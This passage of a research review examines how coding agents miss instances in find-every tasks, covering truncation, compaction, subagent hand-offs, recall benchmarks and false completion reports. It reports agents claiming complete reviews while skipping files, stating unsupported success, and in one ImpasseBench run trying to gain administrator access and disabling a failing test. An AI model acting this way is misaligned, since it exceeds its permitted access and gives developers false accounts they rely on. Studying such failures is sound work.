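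| Claude Code | Running a shell command, such as `grep` | 30,000 characters read back by default, with a separate limit on what goes straight into the conversation | For long successful output, a preview and the path of a file |
| Claude Code | Reading a text file | 25,000 tokens per call by default | The first part and a notice that it is partial, or an error if the file is over 256 KB |
| Codex | Any tool call | 12,000 tokens in a sample configuration | A marker with the number of tokens removed |
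| Gemini CLI | Searching text | Optional maximums, in total and per file | A count of matches at the top of the results |

The Claude Code limits come from the same documentation of 5 December 2026. Users can raise some of them, and in recent versions the model can request a large file in one piece. Glob sorts its results by modification time, so when a file was last modified may determine whether it appears in the list of 100.

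The 12,000-token figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes from OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, which doesn't present it as the default. The file uses GPT-5.5 as an example model, so the figure may be out of date. At an assumed 30 tokens per matching line, 12,000 tokens would hold about 400 matches. The marker appears in *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results (#14258)*, a change to Codex's code that sets a default of 10,000 tokens for one of its modes.

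The *Tools reference* for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lists the two optional maximums. The *File system tools reference* shows a search result that begins with the number of matches, but the page gives no default maximum.

All three agents therefore have some way of telling the model how much there is or that something is missing, but the model still has to act on it. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined logs of coding sessions and found that agents never asked for the second part of a response that had been cut off, but continued with their next step. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites Petrova and colleagues, whose agents rarely requested the rest of a long response. An agent can also recover missing matches with several narrower searches, so these findings don't prove that the agents never saw those matches.

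### Records that a search lists, counts or omits

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a search shows only some of the matches. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match the name, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied what the search returned and recorded how often the agent took an irreversible action, such as cancelling a reservation, without asking.

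They ran 36 earlier models and three of the newest in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent acted even though two records matched.

| What the search returned | Earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
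| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One record and no warning | 79% | 93–100% |

When only one record existed, the earlier models acted in 80 per cent of runs. A note that other records might match barely changed that rate, and even when given an exact count, they still acted in more than half of all runs. Most of these models could report the count correctly when asked, so they had not simply overlooked it.

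Whenever the search's count included the second record, the newest models opened it, and then never acted. They also responded well to a note in the search result, but much less reliably to a limit stated only in the tool's description. Without any warning, they treated the one visible record as the only one, which was reasonable because nothing they had seen suggested another.

More reasoning also helped. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in fewer than 10 per cent of runs at a low reasoning setting and in over 90 per cent at a high one. At the high setting, it acted in fewer than 5 per cent of runs.

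Unlike find-every questions, these tasks required the agent to choose only one record, and the missing record was a single search away. Collecting 300 further matches from a long search result takes much more persistence. But the experiment suggests that old findings about agents ignoring cut-off results may not hold for the newest models, as long as the result contains a warning. A developer can help by asking the agent to count the matches before listing them. In Claude Code, Grep's count covers every match even when the tool shortens the list of files.

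*Stratum* (2026) proposes tools that never cut off output silently. Every tool response includes the page number, the total number of pages and whether more content exists. The agent can then stop at page 2 of 3 if it has already found the answer. That is sensible when the question has one answer, but an agent asked for every instance would miss any on page 3.

### Files read in part and code misjudged

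A text search returns single lines, and the model often needs more code to judge them, which agents tend to read in excerpts. In *ContextBench*, GPT-5 viewed an average of 119 lines at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 viewed 30 and Mistral's Devstral 2 viewed 12. Short excerpts use fewer tokens, but they may leave out a nearby line that the model needs to judge the match.

This happened to Prometheus, another agent in the benchmark, when it worked on Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. It read two methods of a class but not the constructor, then passed the class a kind of input that the constructor does not accept, and 26 tests failed. The file had come up in the agent's search, so judging by a log of file names alone, the agent would have seemed to have found what it needed.

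A model can also read the right lines and draw the wrong conclusion. Such errors caused 17 per cent of the index agents' wrong answers in the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues. When a model is asked for every instance, this kind of error can make it leave out a real instance or include a wrong one. A developer can spot a wrongly rejected instance more easily if the agent also lists the candidates it rejected.

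### Summaries, hand-offs and compressed context

When a long search brings the conversation near its maximum length, an agent may replace earlier parts, which may include the first instances it found, with a shorter version. OpenAI calls this compaction. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a setting for how many tokens trigger it automatically in Codex, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* explains that the model "retains key prior state with fewer conversation tokens." A shorter version such as "most callers are in the checkout module" is useful for fixing a bug but can omit the individual callers needed for a complete list.

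Some agents shorten tool results much earlier. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that reduces each result to a summary, typically of 50 to 200 characters. It saves long output to a file and leaves a 500-character preview and the file's location in the conversation, so the agent has to read the file to see the full result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* cites work by Fan and colleagues in which agents rarely retrieved observations from such storage.

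None of these sources measures how many instances agents lose to compaction or shortened results. The evidence on subagents is stronger, because Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code's main agent receives only a subagent's final result, not its searches or their output. If a subagent finds 30 callers and names the 10 most important, the main agent cannot identify the other 20 from that result.

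Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested one set-up with subagents, which made 69 per cent of its tool calls. Failed hand-offs caused more of its wrong answers than anything else, and in 91 per cent of those cases the main agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. The researchers ran the subagents in one general-purpose program, so the rate could differ in Claude Code or Codex. A developer can reduce the risk by having each subagent save every match, with its path and line number, to a file and building the final list from those files.

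### What agents saw and what they reported

The last opportunity to lose an instance comes when the model writes its answer. *ContextBench* offers the closest measurement from real repositories. For each of its 1,136 tasks, expert developers marked the code that someone would need in order to fix the problem. The researchers logged all the code the agent opened. Before it submitted its fix, they also required it to list the sections it had used. They then calculated how much of the necessary code the agent had seen but left off this list:

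```
drop = 1 − (necessary code on the final list / necessary code the agent opened)
```

If an agent opens 100 necessary lines and lists 80 of them, the drop is 20 per cent. For the four models, all from 2025, the average drop was 18 per cent for GPT-5, 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent for Devstral 2. These are much larger than the 2 per cent assumed for the last step of the illustration. If that step lost 18 per cent instead, the developer would receive about 27 of the 40 calls.

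The comparison is imperfect because the agents were not asked to find every instance. They were asked to list only the sections they had examined to create the fix, so a model might reasonably leave out code that had just helped it understand the problem. *ContextBench* attributes some failed fixes to necessary code that the agents found but did not use. The drop alone can't show that the code went unused, since a model may use a passage and then leave it out of the list.

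Stopping early while writing a list, as in the word-list experiments, could explain part of the drop. Instructions to be brief may also contribute. OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex includes instructions to be "very concise" and to use four to six bullet points per list, in order of importance. These instructions suit a summary of code changes, but a model that followed them when asked for every instance would omit most of a set of 40. OpenAI does not report whether the prompt has this effect. A developer can avoid the problem by stating that the list must contain every match, however long it gets, or by asking for a file instead of a message.

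### Finding the step where an instance was lost

A developer who knows of a missing instance can look for its file and line in the trace:

| What the trace contains | Where the agent lost the instance |
|---|---|
| The file never appears in any tool output | The searches did not match it, or the tool skipped it or cut it off |
| The file appears in a search result, but the agent never opened the relevant lines | The agent did not follow up the match |
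| The relevant lines appear in a tool's output, and the model rejected them | The model misjudged them |
| The model accepted the instance, but it is not in the answer | The agent lost it in a summary, a hand-off or the final writing |

If the agent used subagents, the developer needs their traces as well. The developer also needs to rely on the tools' output rather than the model's description of it. In one *ContextBench* run, Devstral 2 wrote 107 commands in a single message, along with remarks claiming, for example, that the tests had passed, before the system had run any of the commands.

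The step that decides the outcome can come long before the visible mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied 47 failed attempts to fix bugs. The researchers continued the attempts many times from intermediate points to estimate how the chance of success changed along the way, which reading the traces alone would not have shown. The decisive step typically came 28 per cent of the way through, or around step 21 of a 75-step run. Seven of the 47 attempts showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit.

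A trace also cannot establish why the model stopped searching. It may contain a reason, such as "I have now found all callers", but the model can write that sentence whatever made it stop. Many of the earlier models that Zhao and colleagues tested mentioned the count of two in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. The researchers could say that listing the second record made agents more cautious, because they changed only what the search returned. They were more careful about the finding that agents which opened the second record rarely acted. The agents chose whether to open it, so whatever made them look may also have made them cautious.

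## Benchmarks of recall on real codebases

A trace can show where an agent lost one instance, but estimating how much of the true answer agents usually find takes many questions. Each question also needs a reference answer, which is hard to produce for real code. A program can compute which of 15 words contain a double letter, but deciding which of several thousand Java files break a security rule takes expert labour or a trusted tool.

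Nazari and colleagues built their benchmark from static analysis tools, which contain hundreds of rules about suspicious code and list the places that break each rule. They turned 182 of these rules into plain questions and used the tools' lists as reference answers. Of the benchmarks on real code, theirs comes closest to a request for every instance.

SpotBugs, the open-source checker for Java, supplied 142 of the questions. One of its rules flags loops that count with a floating-point variable, and another flags methods with suspicious names, such as `equal` where the programmer probably meant `equals`. The other 40 questions came from GitHub Security Lab, which publishes queries for finding security flaws in code written in several languages. The 13 codebases ranged from about 149,000 to 6.4 million lines.

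The researchers compared their own tool, Merlin, with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. They gave Gemini the code in batches along with each question, while Claude Code searched the code with tools such as grep. In Merlin, a language model writes a query and a static analysis program runs it over the whole codebase.

| System | Macro recall | Micro recall | Macro precision | Micro precision |
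|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Merlin | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

### Averaging over questions or over instances

The two kinds of recall in the table answer different questions. Macro recall is the average of the recall on each question, so every question counts equally. Micro recall pools the instances from all questions, so every instance counts equally:

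```
macro recall = average over all questions of (instances found / true instances)
micro recall = total instances found / total true instances
```

Suppose an agent finds all 4 instances for one question and 40 of 400 for another. Its macro recall is the average of 100 and 10 per cent, which is 55 per cent. Its micro recall is 44 out of 404, or 11 per cent.

Claude Code found half of the reference answer on an average question (macro recall), but only about a fifth of all the instances (micro recall). Micro recall weights each question by its number of instances, so it can be lower than macro recall only if recall tends to be worse on questions with more instances. This fits the constructed experiments, in which each additional item gave a model another chance to stop too early.

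The drop from 0.50 to 0.21 doesn't prove that long answers cause omissions. The number of reported locations varied by several orders of magnitude between questions, so a few questions could dominate the total. If one question accounted for 60 per cent of all instances and Claude Code found 2 per cent of those, it could find half of the rest and still have a micro recall of 0.21. Questions with many instances may also involve harder rules or larger codebases.

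Merlin's results make the length of the answer a more plausible cause. Its micro recall was about the same as its macro recall, so the questions with many instances were not hard for every method. A query does not become less reliable as the number of matches grows. But the comparison somewhat favours Merlin, because the reference answers to the 40 Security Lab questions came from the same analysis program that Merlin uses.

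Merlin also listed far more entries than Claude Code. Dividing micro recall by micro precision gives the number of entries a system listed per instance in the reference answers, which is about 2.6 for Claude Code and about 21 for Merlin. A developer who used Merlin for all 182 questions would miss far fewer instances but would have many more entries to check. Some of the extra entries were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete.

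Gemini had low recall and precision. Many of the locations it reported were closing braces or empty lines, which a developer could dismiss at a glance. Splitting large codebases into batches probably hurt its results, and some of its runs ended without any answer. Gemini and Claude Code differ in both model and method, so the table can't show how much of the gap between them comes from Claude Code's search tools.

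In the Java example, both systems missed all four constructors that call an overridable method, in a codebase that the researchers used for a separate study with programmers. If each system found instances independently at its average rate, Gemini, at 13 per cent, would miss all four more than half the time, and Claude Code, at 50 per cent, about 6 per cent of the time. But instances of one rule are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misunderstands what makes a method overridable, or searches for the wrong thing, can easily miss every instance at once. A macro recall of 0.50 may therefore be an average of nearly complete lists and useless ones.

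### How far to trust these figures

SpotBugs misses some instances of its own rules. Nazari and colleagues asked programmers to label a random sample of the reported locations as relevant or irrelevant. By those labels, Merlin had higher precision and recall than SpotBugs. The precision figures in the table are therefore probably too low, and the recall figures could be wrong in either direction.

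SpotBugs reported nothing in the entire codebase for 24 of the questions. Recall is undefined when there are no true instances, so the macro figures cover only 158 questions. Recall therefore doesn't measure whether a system correctly answers "none", although developers often ask about a rule because they hope nothing breaks it.

Many of the deliberately faulty test files that come with SpotBugs also have names or comments that hint at the fault. `ConfusingParenting.java`, for instance, contains the confusing class declarations that one of the rules describes. Claude Code had a macro recall of 0.55 on the SpotBugs questions but only 0.33 on the Security Lab questions, and the researchers suspect that the hints explain the difference. Ordinary code seldom contains such hints, so 0.33 may be closer to the recall a developer would get. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, including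 the programming languages.

Private code could be harder still, given how much the renaming experiments by Chen and colleagues slowed agents down in well-known public projects.

Both tested models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with stronger ones. A current agent would probably score higher, but the study can't show by how much. Repeating the study would be slow. Because of Anthropic's usage limits, the researchers could ask Claude Code only about ten questions an hour, and the full set used up nearly two weekly allowances.

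### Finding the code needed to fix a bug

Other benchmarks use newer models but set different tasks. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 848 bug reports and other issues from 203 open-source projects. For each issue, the agents had to return the five most relevant regions of code, each given as a file and a range of lines, but did not have to fix anything.

To make the reference answers, the researchers collected at least two successful attempts by strong models to resolve each issue. They kept the lines that all the attempts had read, used a language model to add other important passages, and checked the result by hand. The average reference answer contained 1,578 lines in 4.3 files. The table shows how much of the reference answers each system returned. All the systems, including Claude Code, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, except BM25, a standard method of ranking text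 by keywords.

| System | Recall of files | Recall of lines | Precision of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Codex | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AweAgent | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| CoSIL | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| BM25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The general coding agents found about two thirds of the files but only 14 to 19 per cent of the lines, because they chose short passages. Judging by the averages, Claude Code returned roughly 400 lines per issue, or 80 per region, while the reference regions averaged more than 300 lines each. The limit of five regions was not the main obstacle, since the reference regions reached a line recall of 0.95 under the same limit.

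CoSIL, a research system that follows the connections between pieces of code, found fewer of the files than the others but covered far more of the lines. They all used the same model, so the difference must come from how CoSIL searches.

Changing the model had less effect on the overall pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran one simple agent with six models. File recall ranged from 0.34 for GLM-4.7 to 0.66 for GPT-5.4, and line recall never exceeded 0.19.

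This task differs from a find-every question in two ways. The agents had to choose the most relevant code rather than find everything. Also, no rule determines whether a line belongs in the answer; a line counts mainly because several successful agents happened to read it.

### Files affected by a change

A developer who changes one file often needs to know which others to update. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) built 58 tasks of this kind from the history of open-source projects. Each task gives the system a change to one file and the reason for it, and the system has to find the other files that the change affects.

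One task comes from clap, a library for reading command-line options. The library already let an option have a default value that applies only under a certain condition, and the change in this task allows several such values. The reference answer is the file that declares the new feature and a test file, both of which the project's developers changed at the same time.

Qin and Xie tested search methods on these tasks, not agents. The best was an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers and ranks files by how similar their numbers are to the query's. Its top 20 files included 71 per cent of the affected files, compared with 50 per cent for BM25. No method got more than 49 per cent into its top five. The answers averaged only 1.7 files, so these figures are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on changes that affect dozens of files.

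They did test agents on 287 other tasks. These asked for the tests that go with a change, the additional files needed to deal with a reviewer's comment, or the source of a test failure. A typical answer was one or two files. The table shows how often the agents never came across any of them:

| Agent | Tasks in which it reached no correct file |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, with a restricted set of tools | 35% |
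| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 27% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29% |

An agent that reached no correct file had a recall of zero by this measure. Some of these agents may have been scored wrongly, because the reference answers come from what developers changed or what evidence in the project's history supports. Qin and Xie acknowledge that other files could have been just as useful.

The agents and the search methods often missed different files. In 17 per cent of the tasks, the top 20 results from a larger embedding model included a correct file when Codex with GPT-5.4 reached none. The reverse happened in 10 per cent. Together, the two would have reached at least one correct file in about 90 per cent of the tasks, compared with 73 per cent for Codex alone.

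A small follow-up experiment suggests that the agents also stopped too soon. Qin and Xie gave Codex with GPT-5.5 a fixed set of search tools and 45 tasks. It averaged 3.7 tool calls per task and reached a correct file in 23 of them. When they showed it randomly chosen wrong files before it started, it averaged 8.5 calls and reached a correct file in 33. The wrong files contained no part of the answer, so they probably prompted the agent to keep looking. Qin and Xie ran each task only once per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

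Even when Codex started with all the correct files, its final selection of up to three files had an average F1 of only 0.63. Better searching would not have fixed these errors.

### Larger codebases and company tasks

Most of these projects are much smaller than a large company's code, which may be spread over many repositories. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long review of how to test and operate coding agents, Jarmak (2026) treats the idea that results from a public single-repository benchmark carry over to company code as an assumption that needs testing. *CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026) is a set of 370 tasks meant to be closer to company code. The tasks draw on more than 40 projects, including Kubernetes and Linux, and range from fixing bugs to tracing a vulnerability across several repositories.

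Jarmak ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, in two set-ups. In one, it had a local copy of all the code and the usual tools, such as grep. In the other, it had no local copy and used search tools made by Sourcegraph, the company that published the results. These tools can look up where a symbol comes from and search across repositories.

The agent retrieved 33 per cent of the relevant files with the usual tools and 56 per cent with Sourcegraph's. These averages cover 132 and 179 runs respectively, so they may not reflect the same mix of tasks. Another agent produced the reference answers after Jarmak had calibrated it against the human labels in *ContextBench*. An error by that agent would count against a system that had found the right files.

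The improvement in recall raised the agent's average task score by only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a later comparison on 288 tasks, Sourcegraph reported that its tools raised file recall from 0.12 to 0.27 while task scores stayed effectively the same. The flat scores are more credible than the rise in recall, because a company has little reason to publicise a result that doesn't favour its own product. They also show that an agent can often complete a task without finding all the files that a reference answer lists.

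Most of the 370 tasks are not find-every questions, though some that involve tracing dependencies or planning migrations come close. The benchmark's file recall measures which files the agent retrieved while working, not which items it would have put on a list.

### Looking for every bug

In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), the most open-ended of these benchmarks, agents are asked to find all the bugs in a repository. The reference answer consists of 2,457 bugs in 20 projects of at most 200,000 lines of code each. The agents saw the code as it stood on 1 January 2025. Each bug was already there on that date, and the project's maintainers fixed it within the next 18 months.

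Paina and colleagues tested ten models, including several from 2026. These results show how much the outcome depended on the set-up:

| Model | Set-up | Bugs reported | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One session per repository | 86 | 0.6% | $94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 740 sessions on small groups of files | 3,472 | 7.9% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One session per repository | 65 | 0.9% | $1 |
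| GPT-5.6 Luna | 740 sessions on small groups of files | 2,774 | 7.6% | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, highest reasoning setting tested | 740 sessions on small groups of files | 6,636 | 17.3% | $131 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning setting | 740 sessions on small groups of files | 8,285 | 20.8% | $1,185 |

In a single session, Claude Sonnet 5 reported about four bugs per repository, whereas the reference answer listed 123 on average. Even if every report had matched a different reference bug, its recall would have been 3.5 per cent. Dividing the files among many sessions raised recall roughly tenfold. Much of the gain remained when the researchers replaced their detailed instructions with a minimal prompt that named the files to check. A developer with a large codebase can do the same by asking about one folder at a time, as long as the agent can look up code elsewhere.

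Despite the low recall, most of the agents' reports seem to have described real bugs. At most 8.1 per cent of the reports in these many-session runs matched the reference answer, but a panel of other models judged about 85 per cent of a sample to be real bugs, and a human grader who checked some of the same reports mostly agreed. The agents had found many bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. They reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, for instance, while the maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support.

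Asking for every bug is very different from asking for every call to a function, because nobody knows how many bugs a project contains and people disagree about what counts as one. The researchers also rejected 12 of the 100 reference bugs they checked by hand. A recall of 20.8 per cent is the share of the maintainers' fixes that an agent anticipated, so it is weak evidence of how many instances of a precise rule the same agent would find.

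Repeated runs found additional bugs, but they also tended to miss the same ones. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, had an average recall of 15.9 per cent over five runs, and the combined reports from all five reached 26.7 per cent. When nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had all missed a reference bug, another model found it only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when all nine had found it. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that neither has missed anything.

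### Where the benchmarks agree

Agents that can search an entire codebase often stop before they have found everything, and searching more widely usually increases recall. Paina and colleagues increased recall with more sessions and more reasoning, and CoSIL did so by following connections in the code. Codex reached more of the right files after making more than twice as many tool calls. Recall can be several times higher in one set-up than in another that uses the same model, so a model's name alone is a poor guide to how complete its lists will be.

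The results for precision are less consistent. In *SWE-Explore*, more than half of the lines Claude Code returned were in the reference answer, and its main problem was missing lines. On the questions by Nazari and colleagues, Claude Code's measured precision was lower than its recall, but its true precision is unknown because the reference answers were incomplete. So a developer cannot assume that the entries on a list are right and check only for missing ones.

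The 14 to 19 per cent in *SWE-Explore* makes the agents' selections look less useful than they were, because many of the missing lines were evidently helpful background that a fix could do without or that the model could guess. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the missing lines by asking a fixed agent to resolve 150 of the issues using only the selected code, with the rest of the repository hidden. The agent resolved 60 per cent with the full reference answer and 48 per cent with Claude Code's much shorter selection.

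In a further test on easier issues, the researchers removed whole regions from the reference answer. The success rate stayed low until the agent could see between half and three quarters of the regions, and then rose sharply. Irrelevant code did much less harm than missing code. The agent therefore needs enough of the right code to fix an issue, but different selections of that code may work.

The correct entries on a list of every caller don't make up for a missing one. If a function has 40 callers and a developer changes what it expects from them, updating 39 still leaves one broken. High file recall doesn't guarantee a complete list, because an agent can open the right file and overlook one of the calls in it.

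Refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, lies between these two kinds of task. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that success on its refactoring tasks depended strongly on whether the agent had identified every file that needed changing. One *CodeScaleBench* task was to refactor Strata, a finance library, which required changes to seven files. According to Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*, the agent with the usual tools changed two of them correctly and left the other five unchanged.

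## Records of agents reporting unfinished work as complete

An incomplete list does less harm if the agent states what it left out. Several studies from 2026 checked whether agents do this by comparing what they wrote at the end of a run with what they had done. The tasks were programming jobs and file reviews, not requests to find every instance, so the rates do not apply directly to lists. But the agents similarly claimed that their work was complete, and the studies suggest some reasons why such claims are often false.

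### How much a report of completion is worth

*Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long programming projects. Each project was a chain of 5 to 15 steps, such as moving a Lua interpreter from one version to the next, and each step built on the code the agent had already written. Agents had two to four hours per step, and automatic tests, mostly hidden from the agent, determined whether the agent passed.

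The researchers sampled 2,157 steps and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the agents' final reports, without telling it which model had done the work or whether the step had passed. Agents reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming in 52 per cent of the failed steps and 73 per cent of the passed steps.

If 100 steps passed and 100 failed, agents would give clean reports on 73 of the passed steps and 52 of the failed ones. A clean report would therefore raise the estimated chance that a step passed only from 50 to 58 per cent (73 of 125). If the agent named a shortcoming or ended without a final report, the chance would fall to 36 per cent (27 of 75).

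For any other success rate *p*, the same calculation is:

```
P(passed | clean report) = 0.73p / (0.73p + 0.52(1 − p))
```

Only 35 per cent of the steps in the benchmark passed, which gives 43 per cent after a clean report. The value of a clean report also depends on the model:

| Model | Steps passed, overall | Steps passed, after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% |
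| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 named specific gaps in 68 per cent of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52 per cent, while no other model did so in more than 37 per cent. When a model often admits gaps, a report from it that mentions none is more informative.

An agent's report can be true even when the step failed. In the projects about making code faster, an agent had to produce correct output and beat the speed of a reference solution, and 88 per cent of the failed steps produced correct output but were too slow. An agent that reported correct, faster code in those cases may have told the truth.

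Lack of time explains few of the failures. Only 12 per cent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Even the agents that named a failing check or a missing feature typically stopped with about an hour left.

### Reviews that skipped files

A request to review every file in a folder is closer to asking for every instance of something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five such requests, including a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection fitted into the models' context windows, and the smallest was about 17,000 tokens. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped their review.

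The researchers used a lenient standard for coverage. A file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared in the output of the agent's tools. These are the results of 1,140 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| It skipped files and disclosed this | 152 | 13% |
| It skipped files and did not disclose this | 213 | 19% |
| It skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

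At most 47 per cent of the claims of a complete review were true. This figure assumes that all 366 agents that covered every file also said so, which would make 366 of 775 claims true.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 77 per cent, but they had told their users that the review was incomplete.

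In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews in which the agent hid or denied the gap rose from 81 to 94 per cent. The number of such misleading reviews still fell, from 276 to 183.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers chose large collections with defects spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably lead to false claims. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also now have successors.

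### Reports from real projects

The problem also occurs in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for developers of public projects. Of these, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work.

The study also examined 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong. The most common type, with 110 claims, was overstated completeness. In one case, a developer wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain on a settings page. The agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used plain text fields. This is the same kind of mistake as missing a caller when asked to find every caller of a function. Another agent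 reported that it had added a tooltip in seven locations, but in one of them it had imported the tooltip code and never used it.

This second collection contains only errors that a user noticed, so it probably underrepresents omissions, which are harder to notice. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

Agents' admissions of incomplete work seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record of the work, and all nine claimed the work was complete. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and none of them contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but a developer has little reason to doubt an agent that admits to skipping something.

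### Evidence that agents explained away

In many of the failed steps in *Multi-Step SWE*, the agent had already come across evidence of the defect. Zeng and colleagues describe three cases:

- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on PDAL, a library for three-dimensional scan data. It saw the value NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the code from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.
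- Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test for a mail server that had two arguments of a command in the wrong order. It then changed the server to match its test, although the official standard was in its workspace.
- Claude Fable 5.1 was moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3.14. Its own type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data, flagged 11 methods. The agent judged them acceptable.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested on a larger scale whether agents act on such evidence. (This team is separate from those behind the word lists and the disguised repositories.) Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, uses bugs that an agent could normally fix but adds an obstacle, such as a source folder the agent cannot write to. When the obstacle required outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to recognise the problem in 98.6 per cent of runs, after 7.5 steps on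 average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34 per cent of the runs reached the 80-step limit.

In one ImpasseBench run, Gemini 3.5 Flash learned by its fifth step that it could not edit the source code. It then tried to gain administrator access, edited a throwaway copy of the code and disabled the failing test. The researchers also observed agents claiming success that the record does not support, but they mainly measured how long agents carry on and what they attempt, not how often they make such claims. ImpasseBench is therefore good evidence that agents can fail to act on relevant facts they have, but weaker evidence about false reports.

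### Agents that kept working after a correct fix

Agents can also stop later than necessary. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later tested each version to find when the agent had first fixed the bug. The agent did not have this information.

In the main tests, with the open models Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct fix. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and worked for another 10 steps. Across the models, agents spent about half to two thirds of the extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and most of the rest looking through the code. In 1 to 8 per cent of runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

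These results are compatible with those of *Multi-Step SWE*, where agents stopped with time left and work unfinished, because in both studies the agent had to judge for itself when it was done. It stopped once its own checks satisfied it, which may be well after it has fixed an easy bug or well before it has finished a difficult job. Time spent is therefore a poor sign of success. When the same model both passed and failed the same step in *Multi-Step SWE*, its successful and unsuccessful sessions lasted about equally long.

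The studies also differed in the runs and tasks they covered. Cim and colleagues calculated the lag only for runs that ended with a correct fix, which excluded runs that stopped before finding one. Their tasks were mostly single bug fixes, whereas a step in *Multi-Step SWE* could require thousands of lines of code.

The same thing can happen with a list. For example, an agent that always runs six searches before it answers would run five unnecessary ones if the first found every instance, but would stop too soon if some instances went by a name that none of the six covered.

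### Possible reasons for false completeness claims

An agent may mistakenly conclude that it has found everything because nothing in its context window shows what it missed. For example, a search for `charge(` would not return `bill(order)`. This explanation is plausible for lists, but none of these studies measured how many false claims it causes. It is less convincing for the file reviews, where the agents could have compared a directory listing with the files they had opened. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so a few overlooked files don't fully explain the false claims.

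Cut-off tool output can also look complete. Zhao and colleagues measured this in searches where a single record was hidden, but applying their result to long lists is still an inference.

An agent can also cut off a tool's output. In a case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". It saw that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". The line it kept showed that the check had run, but not whether Biome had found errors. A later check found a formatting error.

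Training may reward answers that look finished. During training, a model produces many answers, and a person or program scores them. If the scorer cannot tell whether the agent opened every file, an answer that confidently claims a complete review may score higher than one that admits the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues also suggest a second possible cause. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always finished them, its claims of completion would always have been true, and training would never have taught it the difference between claiming to finish and finishing.

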